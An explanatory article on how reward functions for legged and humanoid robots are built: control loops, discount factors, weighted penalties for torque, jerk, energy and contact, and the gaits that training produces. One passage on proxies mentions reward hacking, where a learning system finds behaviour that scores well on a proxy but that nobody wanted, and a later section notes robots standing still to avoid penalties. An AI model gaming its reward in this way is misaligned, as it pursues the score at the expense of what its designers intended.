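# Reward functions for physical robots and the risks of values set by engineers

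## What is a robot's reward function, and what does it control?

A reward function is a formula that gives a number for each moment of a robot's behaviour. Engineers write it to specify what they want the robot to do. For example, a walking robot might earn points for moving at the commanded speed and lose points for rocking its body or straining its motors. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's control program to maximise the total. This method, called reinforcement learning, has become the standard way to teach legged robots to walk. The reward function is a clear example of built-in values, which are criteria of good and bad that a designer fixes before the robot starts to learn. Acquired values, by contrast, are criteria that a robot forms from its own experience.

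### One loop of a walking robot

A walking robot repeats a short cycle for as long as it runs. In *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), which used simulated versions of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, the cycle ran 50 times a second. Each cycle starts with readings of the joints' angles and speeds, and of the body's acceleration, rate of turn and direction of gravity, which come from an inertial measurement unit in the body. These readings, the commanded speed and the robot's previous action go into the policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does. The policy outputs twelve numbers, a target angle for each leg joint.

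A target angle does not yet move a leg. A simpler controller converts it into torque, the turning force of the motor, by a formula that *GaitSpan* (2026) gives as common practice for humanoids:

torque = K_p × (target angle − present angle) − K_d × joint speed

K_p acts like the stiffness of a spring and K_d like a damper. Bohlinger and Peters set K_p to 60 and K_d to 3, so a resting joint a tenth of a radian (about six degrees) short of its target receives 6 newton-metres of torque. This inner controller usually runs faster than the policy. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), it runs at 200 cycles a second and the policy at 50, so the motors get four corrections for every decision. The legs move, the sensors produce new readings, and the cycle repeats.

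During training the cycle has one more step, the reward. The humanoid reward in *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) has four terms. Two add points for matching the commanded speed and the commanded rate of turn, up to 2.3 points together for a perfect match. The other two are penalties, which subtract 0.6 times the squared rate at which the body pitches and rolls, and 0.000004 times the sum of the squared joint torques. These multipliers, called weights, set how much each term counts relative to the others. The torque weight is tiny, but it multiplies large numbers, because the torques are squared. With twelve joints at 30 newton-metres each, the torque penalty would be about 0.04 points.

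Learning does not seek the highest reward at each moment. It seeks the highest return, the sum of rewards over a whole run. Usually later rewards count for less, because the algorithm multiplies each one by a further power of a discount factor γ, a number slightly below one:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When engineers choose a robot's discount factor, they decide how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that a discount factor of 0.97 helped when a humanoid only had to walk at a commanded velocity, and 0.99 helped when it had to follow a human motion such as a dance. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for 22% as much as an immediate one under 0.97, and about 60% as much under 0.99. Under 0.97, a fall two seconds away counts for roughly a twentieth as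 much as a fall now. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, treats the discount factor as part of the objective.

Most training programs also learn a value function, which predicts the return still to come from a given situation. Suppose a shove leaves the robot tilting. The robot hasn't been penalized yet, but the predicted return drops immediately because robots in that position have usually fallen. The learning algorithm uses these predictions to judge an action before all its consequences are known. The algorithm builds this estimate from the reward function that the engineers supply, and despite its name, the value function has little to do with moral values.

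### What a weight decides

A delivery robot might earn one point for every metre of progress towards its destination and lose *w* points for every kilojoule of energy it uses. In ten minutes, a steep short cut brings it 600 metres closer and uses 90 kilojoules, while a level detour brings it 450 metres closer and uses 40. If *w* is 1, the short cut scores 510 and the detour 410. If *w* is 4, the short cut scores 240 and the detour 290, so the detour becomes the better route. The scores are equal when *w* is 3, which makes one kilojoule worth three metres of progress.

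The streets and motors were the same in both cases, and the formula has no term for hills. The formula controls how possible behaviours are ranked, and the robot's conduct follows from the top-ranked one. In *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), the general rule for weighted rewards is to add up each term separately over the run, multiply each total by its weight, and sum the results. Only the ratio between weights therefore affects the ranking, so doubling both the points for progress and the penalty for energy would leave the robot on the same route. Some options lose under any weights, such as a third route that gains 400 metres for 100 kilojoules, because the detour gains more distance and uses less energy.

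The ranking also doesn't reflect anything the formula omits. The level detour still scores 290 even if it runs along a crowded pavement and the robot forces people to step into the road.

Other fields have their own names for nearly the same quantity. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) equates the return of a run in reinforcement learning with utility in utility theory, and with the negative of cost in motion planning and control theory. A cost function is therefore a reward function with its sign reversed, so the goal is to minimize it. In Lee's example of a mobile robot approaching a docking station, the cost at each step is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the station, the squared speed and the squared acceleration command. The reward is the negative of that sum.

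A reward function corresponds less closely to a utility function. A utility function scores a whole course of events, and utility theory uses it to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, by averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The score need not be a sum of rewards for each step. For example, a utility function could score the delivery robot by its worst moment, and no simple sum of scores for separate moments would reproduce that ranking.

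### Training in simulation and planning on the move

A formula of this kind can be used in two places. One is training, which mostly happens in simulation. Bohlinger and Peters's humanoids fell about 440 times per run, nearly always before they could walk, and few laboratories would want to put real hardware through that. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, describes a typical case. Thousands of simulated humanoids, each with slightly different physical properties, gained years' worth of practice in a few hours. They were rewarded for tracking the commanded velocity, saving power and walking like a human. Figure then ran the trained network, unchanged, on ten real robots.

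After such training, only the policy is loaded onto the robot. For the small two-legged machine in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), the policy is a file of about 1.2 megabytes. The robot receives neither the reward formula nor the value function, which *RoboStep* (2026) describes discarding at deployment. Often the real robot could not compute its own reward. In the *RoboStep* experiments, the reward uses exact contact, safety and success readings that exist only in the simulator. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) point to a similar case on real hardware, where researchers surrounded a robot with thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors to score it during training. A conventional policy does not need that equipment once it has stopped learning, as long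 as its surroundings stay the same.

The other place a reward function is used is in a planner that runs while the robot moves, usually through model predictive control. The planner estimates the robot's current state, uses a model of the physics to predict the results of many possible commands over a short period, and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. It sends only the first command to the motors, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Schramm, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, ran such a planner 50 times a second for a Unitree Go2, a 16-kilogram four-legged robot, looking 0.9 seconds ahead and comparing as few as 30 candidate motions at a time. The planner ran on a desktop computer, and motion-capture cameras tracked the robot. Changing only the weights and targets in the cost function produced walking,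 jumping and, in simulation, a handstand.

Here the robot uses the formula as it runs, so editing it changes the robot's behaviour straight away. Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) give an example from their own Go2 in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*. For the standing controller, which takes over when nobody is commanding a speed, they began with the cost function for trotting and set the commanded foot height to zero. When the robot had to slow down from a sprint, it fell. The cost function penalised stepping too heavily and tilting or sinking too lightly, so the plan with the lowest total penalty left out the extra step that would have steadied the body. Their final weights for standing differ from those for trotting in three places: orientation rises from 1 to 2, body height rises from 5 to 6, and foot height falls from 2 to 0.5. With these weights the robot stopped safely,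 without any change to the neural networks that predict its motion.

If the same fault had been in a trained policy, editing the formula alone would not have changed the robot's behavior. Someone would have had to change the reward weights, train a new policy, test it and install it. Raising *w* from 1 to 4 moves a delivery robot with a planner to the level route at the next solve, but every robot with the trained policy keeps climbing the hill until it gets a new policy file.

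Retraining is faster than it was. Seo and colleagues train a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, using fewer than ten reward terms, while earlier designs often had more than twenty. But they also explain that one round is seldom enough, because tests on the real robot expose errors in the simulator, which engineers must correct before restarting training. Alegre and colleagues add that weights that work in the simulator often don't suit the hardware, where smoothness typically needs a much higher weight. Finding the fault and checking the new policy probably take longer than the computation.

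Some policies are exceptions to this division because they still use reward information after training. Alegre and colleagues trained a policy that takes the weights of seven reward terms as an extra input, so a user can change its behaviour after training by adjusting them. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second network that adjusts the weights while a four-legged robot carries loose cargo. Both methods only rebalance objectives used in training, so accounting for anything the reward terms don't measure still requires more training. Vamplew and Foale describe a policy that needs a record of its past rewards even after deployment. If its utility is, for example, the smaller of two running totals, the best next action depends on which total is lower, so the robot has to keep tracking both.

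Editing a planner's reward weights cannot correct every fault. The planner's predictions may be wrong, or its horizon may be too short to include the consequence that matters. In some situations, the robot physically cannot avoid the bad outcome. In Lee's example, a cart moving at 1 metre per second, with brakes that can slow it by 2 metres per second each second, needs 0.25 metres to stop. If its safety margin begins only 0.15 metres ahead, the cart will enter the margin whatever the weights are.

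### Readings and outcomes

Wherever the formula is used, it can only contain quantities that a computer can access. These seldom include what engineers care about, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.

Even a robot's walking speed may have to be replaced by an estimate in its reward function. Most walking rewards depend on how closely the robot matches a commanded velocity. A simulator provides the robot's true velocity, but a real humanoid has no sensor for it. Bohlinger and Peters explain that it has to come from external motion-capture cameras or from an estimator, a program that infers speed from other readings and can lag, err or run consistently low. Their own reward avoids measured velocity and uses the inertial unit, which senses acceleration. Adding up acceleration over time gives an estimate of speed, but it also adds up the sensor's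 errors. If the sensor read a constant 0.05 metres per second squared too high, a robot standing still would have an estimated speed of 0.5 metres per second after ten seconds. That is the speed Bohlinger and Peters commanded, so the robot would receive the full part of the reward for holding it. They tested their reward in simulation with a noise-free sensor, and they expect such errors to build up on a real machine.

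Better sensors make a robot's measurements more accurate, but the quantities measured may still be only proxies for the outcomes engineers want. Even a perfect speed reading doesn't show whether a delivery robot's parcel arrived dry or whether a child had to jump aside. Motor torque is similarly used as a proxy for wear and energy costs, and research on self-driving cars has used distance from the centre of the lane as a proxy for good driving. Engineers choose these proxies because they usually change together with the outcomes they represent. But when a learning algorithm strongly optimises the proxy alone, it may find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted, a failure known as reward hacking.

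## How are jerk, energy use, acceleration and collisions turned into a single score?

Torque is measured in newton-metres, joint acceleration in radians per second squared and collisions as a count, so they can't be added directly. The weights convert each of them into points. Engineers seldom discuss these conversion rates, but many robotics papers list all their weights in an appendix, and readers can calculate the rates from them.

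In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) give an unusually complete list of reward terms. They trained walking policies on up to 50 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Their reward function has 23 terms. Two give points for following the commanded speed and rate of turn, two are small constant bonuses for every moment a run lasts, and 19 are penalties. The weights are rates per second, because the program multiplies each one by the 0.02-second control step.

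### Points for following the command

The largest positive term rewards the robot for matching the commanded speed:

speed reward = 2.0 × exp(−(speed error)² ÷ 0.25)

A perfect match earns 2.0 points. An error of 0.1 metres per second reduces that to 1.92, an error of 0.5 to 0.74, and an error of 1 to 0.04. The exponential keeps the term between zero and 2.0, so even a very slow robot loses at most 2 points. A squared error would grow without limit and could outweigh all the other terms in the sum.

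But the curve is almost flat far from the target. A robot that cuts its error from 2 metres per second to 1.5 gains practically nothing, so the learning algorithm has little to learn from. In *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending*, Huang, Huang and Hou (2026) trained a simulated Go2 to reach goals on staircases, using two bounded rewards for distance. One has a range of 5 metres and draws the robot in from afar, while the other has a range of 1 metre and gets it to stop in the right place.

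The constant that divides the squared error matters as much as the weight in front of the reward term. A robot that is half a metre per second off its target speed keeps 78% of the speed reward under the formula that He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used for the four-legged ANYmal-D in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, and 37% under Bohlinger and Peters's formula. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), who worked with a Go2 carrying an arm, print a narrower curve in *FT-WBC* that would leave the robot 2%.

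The terms can also be multiplied. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, multiply four such terms, for speed, turning, posture and body height, for transfer to a real four-legged robot. A posture about 11 degrees off target cuts the whole reward to 2%, even if the robot walks at exactly the right speed. If the terms were added, the robot would keep its points for speed.

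### Torque and power

The usual penalty for effort is a weight times the sum of the squared joint torques:

torque penalty = weight × (τ₁² + τ₂² + τ₃² + …)

In an electric motor, torque rises roughly in proportion to current, and heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so squared torque is a fair stand-in for how hot the motors get. Zhong and colleagues warn that sustained load on a leg joint raises the risk of overheating and joint damage. Squaring also favours robots that share the load between joints. Four joints at 10 newton-metres each add up to 400, while a single joint at 40 comes to 1,600.

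Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, so a joint that turns at 5 radians per second under 20 newton-metres delivers 100 watts. Huang and colleagues penalise both mechanical power and squared torque, which they call "stationary power". The name fits because a robot holding a crouch does no mechanical work, so its power term is zero, but its motors still draw current.

When a joint brakes, its torque and speed have opposite signs, so its power is negative. Suppose one joint delivers 100 watts while another absorbs 100. Huang and colleagues add the signed values and get zero, as if the battery recovered all the absorbed energy. Bohlinger and Peters count only positive power and get 100 watts, as if it recovered none. Real motors recover part of the energy. Zhong and colleagues square each joint's power before adding, which penalizes short bursts heavily, whether the joint is delivering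 or absorbing power.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (Marot, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds a term called "tiredness", the squared ratio of each joint's torque to its torque limit. A torque of 20 newton-metres gives a value of 0.25 for a motor with a limit of 40, and 0.04 for a motor with a limit of 100. A plain torque penalty would be the same for both motors, although the weaker one is much closer to its limit.

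Engineers usually quote efficiency as the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance covered. None of these terms measures that. Marot and colleagues calculated it after training, and at 1 metre per second in simulation it was 0.326 for skating and 0.665 for walking. Their reward function doesn't include the ratio. It penalises power and rewards speed at each time step, so the efficiency of the result depends on how the learning algorithm balances the two.

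### Acceleration and jerk

Joint acceleration stands for mechanical shock: vibration, and sudden loads on gears and bearings. Zhong and colleagues compute it from two successive joint speeds:

acceleration penalty = weight × sum over joints of ((speed now − speed one step ago) ÷ step length)²

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, or the third derivative of position. *SmoothVLA* (2026) explains that it reflects how quickly the applied force changes. A passenger would feel high jerk as a jolt, which could also rattle a tray of glasses. That is a reason to penalise jerk, but it is hard to measure because each derivative amplifies sensor noise.

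Suppose a joint is standing still and its angle sensor is off by up to 0.01 radians in either direction, the noise Hu and colleagues add in their simulator. With readings 0.02 seconds apart, the errors alone can produce an apparent speed of up to 1 radian per second, an acceleration of up to 100 radians per second squared, and a jerk of up to 10,000 radians per second cubed. The worst-case error grows a hundredfold with each derivative. Filtering reduces these errors but also delays the readings.

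Tests on a real robot arm show the same problem. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) compares two policies for placing an orange, with 20 runs each, and calculates jerk from logged gripper positions without smoothing. For one policy, jerk averaged 88 metres per second cubed over all control steps, with a standard deviation of 132. The two policies separated cleanly only after jerk was averaged within each run, at 87.8 and 46.3. Jerk was therefore a good measure only over a whole run, but a reward function has to score single moments.

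Engineers therefore often penalise changes in the commands, which the computer knows exactly. Bohlinger and Peters use two such terms, where *a* is the vector of the policy's outputs:

action rate = 3.0 × mean of (a now − a one step ago)²

action smoothness = 0.1 × mean of (a now − 2 × a one step ago + a two steps ago)²

Penalising changes in the robot's commands is close to penalising jerk. The robot's inner controller acts like a spring, so a jump in the target angle causes a jump in force. With Bohlinger and Peters's settings for the Unitree G1 humanoid, a change of 0.1 in one output instantly moves the target by 0.05 radians and changes the torque by 2.25 newton-metres. But the command terms miss jolts that come from outside, because the commands may stay smooth even when the robot stubs its foot on a kerb.

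Papers use "jerk" for different quantities, so the term needs checking when it appears in a table of weights. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), the jerk penalty is the change in joint speed from one time step to the next, which is acceleration multiplied by the length of the time step. Zhong and colleagues use "jerk" for a second difference of target positions, which corresponds to the target's acceleration.

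Without a smoothness term, training tends to add jitter. A learning algorithm explores by adding random noise to the policy's outputs, and *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that policies then tend to fit these rapid fluctuations, which sensor noise and imperfect motors make worse on real hardware. *SmoothVLA* reports that, in simulated arm tasks, fine-tuning a model by reinforcement learning with sparse rewards produced an average jerk about 7% higher than fine-tuning it on demonstrations.

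Engineers can use a true third-order penalty if they apply it to the commands. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares penalties of different orders on four simulated benchmark tasks. Third-order penalties reduced the spread of jerk by 16% to 36% compared with second-order ones. The score fell by 23% in HalfCheetah, a task with a running two-legged figure. In the other three tasks, the scores were equal or differed by less than the scatter between runs. The policy also needed its recent actions as an extra input, because the penalty depended on them and the policy could not otherwise observe them.

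### Contacts and thresholds

The simplest collision penalty is based on a count. Bohlinger and Peters subtract 2.0 for each self-collision, meaning a contact between two parts of the robot's own body. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) explains that such a term is meant to prevent both damaging knocks between limbs and poses in which limbs pass through each other, which a simulator may allow but a real body does not. Because a count doesn't measure force, the penalty is the same whether a wrist brushes the thigh or strikes it.

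A count would not work for feet, because a walking robot has to touch the ground. For feet, engineers usually penalise only the force above a threshold:

contact-force penalty = weight × max(force − threshold, 0)

For ANYmal-D, He and colleagues set the threshold at 700 newtons and the weight at 0.000025. A footfall of 1,000 newtons then subtracts 0.0075 points, while perfectly matching the commanded speed adds 5.0. The penalty would therefore matter much only if the robot stamped persistently.

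The force thresholds for collisions vary widely, depending on what the engineers want to catch. Marot and colleagues count a collision as soon as the force exceeds 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trains a humanoid to move objects, penalizes "illegal contact" starting at 6,000 newtons on any part of the body. That is about the weight of a 600-kilogram object, so the robot can bump into things quite hard without losing points under this term.

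Thresholds are also common for torque and joint angles. He and colleagues penalise torque above 80% of the motor's limit and joint angles above 90% of the joint's limit. If a motor's limit is 50 newton-metres, this torque penalty is zero at both 20 and 40, while a squared-torque penalty quadruples between them. The squared penalty applies to all effort, so it always favours doing less, whereas the threshold penalty only discourages the robot from getting close to the point of damage. Many reward functions, including that of He and colleagues, contain both.

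A penalty that applies only above a threshold can rise steeply once it starts. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) uses a weight of 100 for torque above the permitted share of a joint's maximum. If a joint exceeds that share by one percentage point, the robot loses 1 point, the same penalty as for an undesired contact.

Engineers can write these contact terms because the simulator calculates every force. A real robot could calculate most of the effort and smoothness penalties, with some noise, from its commands, joint sensors and motor currents, but contact terms are harder to calculate. Marot and colleagues list external forces, the body's linear speed and its height above the ground among the quantities that the skating robot's onboard sensors do not provide. Zhong and colleagues add the friction and bounciness of the ground to this list. Hu and colleagues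 supply foot forces only to a value function used in training, not to the policy.

### One step of walking in points

The weights of Bohlinger and Peters can be used to score a single step. Suppose a simulated humanoid walks at exactly the commanded speed. The root-mean-square torque across its joints (the square root of the average squared torque) is 20 newton-metres, so the average squared torque is 400. Its root-mean-square joint acceleration is 100 radians per second squared, and the root-mean-square change in its outputs since the last step is 0.1. One arm is touching the body. The other penalties are zero, and training has reached the stage at which all penalties count in full.

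| Term | Weight × quantity | Points per second | Points for one 0.02 s step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 0.0004 × 20² | 0.16 | 0.0032 |
| Joint acceleration | 0.000005 × 100² | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Action rate | 3.0 × 0.1² | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Self-collision | 2.0 × 1 | 2.00 | 0.0400 |
| Total | | 2.24 | 0.0448 |

The self-collision makes up 89% of the total penalty, enough to cancel the maximum reward for walking at the right speed. The action-rate term has the largest of the four weights, 3.0, but the smallest penalty, so the weights are a poor guide to which penalties are largest.

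Dividing one weight by another shows how much of one quantity carries the same penalty as one unit of the other. One self-collision is penalised as much as 2.0 ÷ 0.0004 = 5,000 squared newton-metres of average torque. For the robot in the example, that equals a rise from 20 newton-metres to about 73 for one step. More realistically, the robot could avoid the collision by holding its arm away from its body, which would raise the torque from 20 to 30 newton-metres. The extra torque adds a penalty of 0.0004 × (900 − 400) = 0.2 per step, a tenth of the collision penalty. The robot therefore scores higher if avoiding each step of contact takes fewer than ten steps, or a fifth of a second, of the higher torque.

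Bohlinger and Peters don't state this exchange rate and may never have calculated it, but the learning algorithm still applies it thousands of times a second across the simulated robots. The rate isn't based on repair costs either. If a touch of the arm does no harm but a hot motor fails after a month, the weights put the priorities in the wrong order, and nothing in the training would reveal it.

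### Falls, floors and gradual penalties

Many training programs end a run when the robot falls. This acts as a penalty without a set value, because the robot loses every reward it would have earned afterwards. In Bohlinger and Peters's setup, a run lasts up to 20 seconds, but early in training it stops if the body sinks below 80% of its standing height. At that stage, a perfect step earns 0.06 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, future steps are worth at most about 6 points, so a fall can lose the robot as much reward as a hundred perfect steps would earn. The height limit loosens during training and disappears once the penalties reach full strength.

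Other researchers also subtract points for the fall itself. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) subtract 200 points when one of their humanoids fails and give 1 point for each step at exactly the right speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, which they use for one of their two learning algorithms, walking at the right speed forever earns 100 points from that term, half the penalty for falling. The same 200-point penalty appears in work by He and colleagues and in *CLOT* (2026), in which a humanoid copies a human operator's movements.

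Ending a run when the robot falls can backfire if penalties push every step's score below zero, because the robot then does better by falling at once. *HLO-AMP* counters this with a bonus of 5.0 for every step the run continues. Bohlinger and Peters give a much smaller bonus, but they also replace any negative total with zero before adding the last part of the score.

That floor limits how much penalties can lower the score. In the worked example, the robot earns 3.05 points per second before penalties, 3.0 for perfect tracking and 0.05 as a bonus. With one self-collision, its total is 0.81. With two, the penalties come to 4.24 and the total stops at zero, so a third self-collision at the same moment, or any amount of extra torque, would not lower the score further.

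The floor also explains why penalties usually need to start small. Bohlinger and Peters begin with large random variations in the policy's outputs, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared difference between two successive random outputs is then 2, so the action-rate penalty alone would be 6 points per second, twice the reward for perfect tracking. Under full penalties, nearly everything an untrained robot tried would score zero, and the algorithm could not use the scores to separate promising attempts from useless ones. To avoid this, they multiply the penalties by a coefficient that rises from zero to one as the robot's performance improves. When the coefficient is 0.5, the penalty for the step in the worked example would be 1.12 points per second instead of 2.24.

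Penalties without a floor can also lead a robot to stand still, because standing still scores well on almost all of them. Hu and colleagues found that adding their penalties made the robot explore less, and they suspect that the penalties favoured standing still. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* uses a two-stage schedule that teaches the robot the task first and adds the terms for smoothness and effort later. The method used by He and colleagues delays only a few terms. They first trained a working controller, then added penalties for moving the joints while standing, to improve how the real robots stood.

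### How far published weights differ

Comparing reward tables takes some care because papers combine joint penalties differently. Bohlinger and Peters average them over the joints, so that one set of weights can serve robots of different builds. Most others add them up, which gives a robot with more joints a larger penalty for the same posture. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) averages within the legs and within the arm, so that neither counts more just because it has more joints. Signs can also mislead. Zhong and colleagues print a positive weight for their contact-force penalty, and Huang and colleagues put a minus sign in both the formula and the weight. Taken literally, both terms would reward the robot for strain, but their descriptions make clear that they are penalties.

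The table below presents six reward functions in comparable terms. The last column gives the torque that, if held in every joint for one step, would incur the same penalty from the squared-torque term alone as one unwanted contact.

| Source | Robot | Perfect speed match | One unwanted contact | Torque of equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlinger and Peters | 50 simulated robots | 2.0 | 2.0 (self-collision) | 71 N m |
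| He and colleagues | ANYmal-D | 5.0 | 1.0 (shank) | 65 N m |
| Sabatini and colleagues | ANYmal B and D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 91 N m |
| Zhong and colleagues | Go2 with arm | 1.0 | 5.0 | 65 N m |
| Huang and colleagues | Go2 on stairs | no speed term | 8.0 (body), 0.2 (calf) | 258 N m (body), 41 N m (calf) |
| Marot and colleagues | Booster T1 on skates | 5.0 | 1.0 | 15 N m |

Four of the six values are between 65 and 91 newton-metres, despite very different weights. The highest is 258, for a body contact on the stairs, and the lowest is 15, for a contact by the skating humanoid, which is about a 280-fold difference in squared torque per joint. The gap is partly because the teams define contact differently, and partly because a torque that is routine for a large robot would be impossible for a small one.

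Size may also explain why Sabatini and colleagues weight squared torque 20 times as heavily for Unitree's smaller A1, Go1 and Go2 (0.0002) as for the ANYmal robots (0.00001). If the heavier ANYmal needs about four and a half times the torque, the two penalties are equal.

Robot size cannot explain why reward weights differ between tables for the same robot. Suppose a Go2 walks at the right speed with 10 newton-metres of torque in each of its twelve leg joints. The torque penalty takes away 16% of its speed reward under Sabatini and colleagues' weights, 12% under those of Zhong and colleagues, and 2% under those of Bohlinger and Peters. Sabatini and colleagues also penalize unwanted contact for ANYmal but list no such penalty for the Go2. They deliberately reused existing reward functions so that they could compare two learning algorithms fairly.

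Engineers probably often copy weights from one another. The weight on joint acceleration is 0.00000025 in the tables of Sabatini and colleagues for five four-legged robots, He and colleagues for ANYmal-D, Zhong and colleagues for the Go2 with an arm, and Hu and colleagues for their own four-legged robot. In the first three tables, the reward for a perfect speed match ranges from 1.0 to 5.0, so the size of the acceleration penalty relative to that reward differs by up to a factor of five. The four teams are unlikely to have arrived at the same weight separately, and seem more likely to have inherited it from the same published code.

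The papers usually explain what a term is for, but rarely how its weight was chosen. Huang and colleagues are an exception. They set a penalty of 8.0 for contact with the body, head, hip or thigh and only 0.2 for contact with the calf, because they consider mild calf contact acceptable. Zhong and colleagues lower the speed weight from 1.0 to 0.7 when the robot also uses its arm, since it then has to balance walking against reaching, but they don't explain why they chose 0.7. Such numbers mostly come from trial and error, which is inefficient because training can take several days, according to He and colleagues.

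## What do robots learn to do when that score is optimised?

After engineers set the weights, they usually have to train a robot to find out what behaviour the formula rewards. Some robots learn gaits much like a sheep's, and others never take a step.

### Energy and gait

A penalty on energy contains no instruction about where a robot should put its feet, yet it can determine the gait. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, demonstrated this with the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms. They trained three policies in simulation, one for each of three target speeds, with the same formula:

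reward = 20 × target speed − 20 × |speed error| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × power

The robot receives the bonus of 20 × target speed at every time step until it falls. Power is the sum over the twelve motors. The formula has no term for rhythm, posture or foot height, but each policy learned its own gait. The table compares each policy's energy use in simulation with that of a model predictive controller, whose gaits Fu and colleagues set by hand.

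| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, planner | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.396 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s | trot, diagonal feet together | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.914 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce, all four feet together | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.714 m/s |

The planner does not directly minimise energy, so its higher energy use is unsurprising. In a more informative test, Fu and colleagues used the planner alone to make the robot walk, trot and bounce over a range of speeds. Each gait used the least energy only in its own part of the range, as biologists have found for horses. The learned policies had therefore used the most efficient of the three gaits at each speed. Biologists compare animals of different sizes by the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by the product of hip height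 and gravitational acceleration. On that measure, the robot's gaits were closest to those of sheep.

Without the energy term, the simulated robots tapped the ground rapidly with their feet. Such movements can burn out real motors, and one of the robots fell after four seconds. Even with the energy term, all ten runs that Fu and colleagues trained on perfectly flat ground ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. Training on slightly uneven ground made the robots lift their feet higher, which other teams often achieve with an extra reward term.

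A single policy for all speeds was harder to train than three specialised ones. It learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted even at speeds where bouncing uses less energy. It learned to bounce after Fu and colleagues had it copy the specialised policies early in training.

Later work confirms that an energy penalty changes the gait, but does not confirm that the gait then changes with speed. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Unitree Go2 on stairs, slopes and rough ground, with twelve training runs for each version of the method. Without an energy penalty, the robot bounded, with a cost of transport of 1.18. With the penalty, it trotted, and its cost of transport was 76% lower, at 0.28. However, it trotted at every commanded speed and never switched to a walk at low speeds.

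Kordos and colleagues suggest that the penalty may need to be divided by the distance covered. Fu and colleagues did not divide by distance either, but they trained a separate policy for each speed. When they tried one policy for all speeds, it also missed a gait. The problem may instead be that training one policy for a range of speeds makes the gaits that use the least energy harder to find.

The energy penalty also helped on the real robot. Kordos and colleagues sent the Go2 over a course with a 10-centimetre step, a 20-centimetre step and a ramp down. The policy trained with the penalty, which trotted, succeeded in four of five attempts. The policy trained without it, which bounded, failed all five, although it had mastered harder terrain in simulation. Kordos and colleagues think the bounding gait was the likely cause of the failures. The bounding robot had no foot on the ground for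 22% to 26% of the time, so small timing errors mattered more. They checked this by adding a 20-millisecond delay to the simulated controls. The bounding robot's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, and the trotting robot's rose from 0.19 to 0.26.

Other controllers from 2025 were trained more directly for natural gaits. Figure rewards its humanoid for mimicking reference trajectories of human walking, because reinforcement learning might otherwise produce a gait without heel strikes, toe-offs or a matching arm swing. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses no reference trajectories. Its reward function switches terms on and off for standing, walking and running, and one term rewards arm swings that counteract the rotation caused by the legs.

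Copying animal motion can save a robot energy even when the reward formula has no energy term. In *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025), a four-legged robot that learned from animal motion had a lower cost of transport than one trained from scratch, probably because the latter tended to jump. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, added a reward for the body's ability to absorb impacts passively, and improved efficiency by up to 32%. Still, a natural-looking gait may not be the most efficient one for a machine. *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025) notes that nobody has clearly shown that animal motion saves energy in robots with fewer joints than an animal.

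### Standing still

A robot can avoid most penalties by standing still, so engineers find it hard to give energy terms much weight. If they weight these terms heavily, the robot may ignore its speed command or not move at all, according to *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots*.

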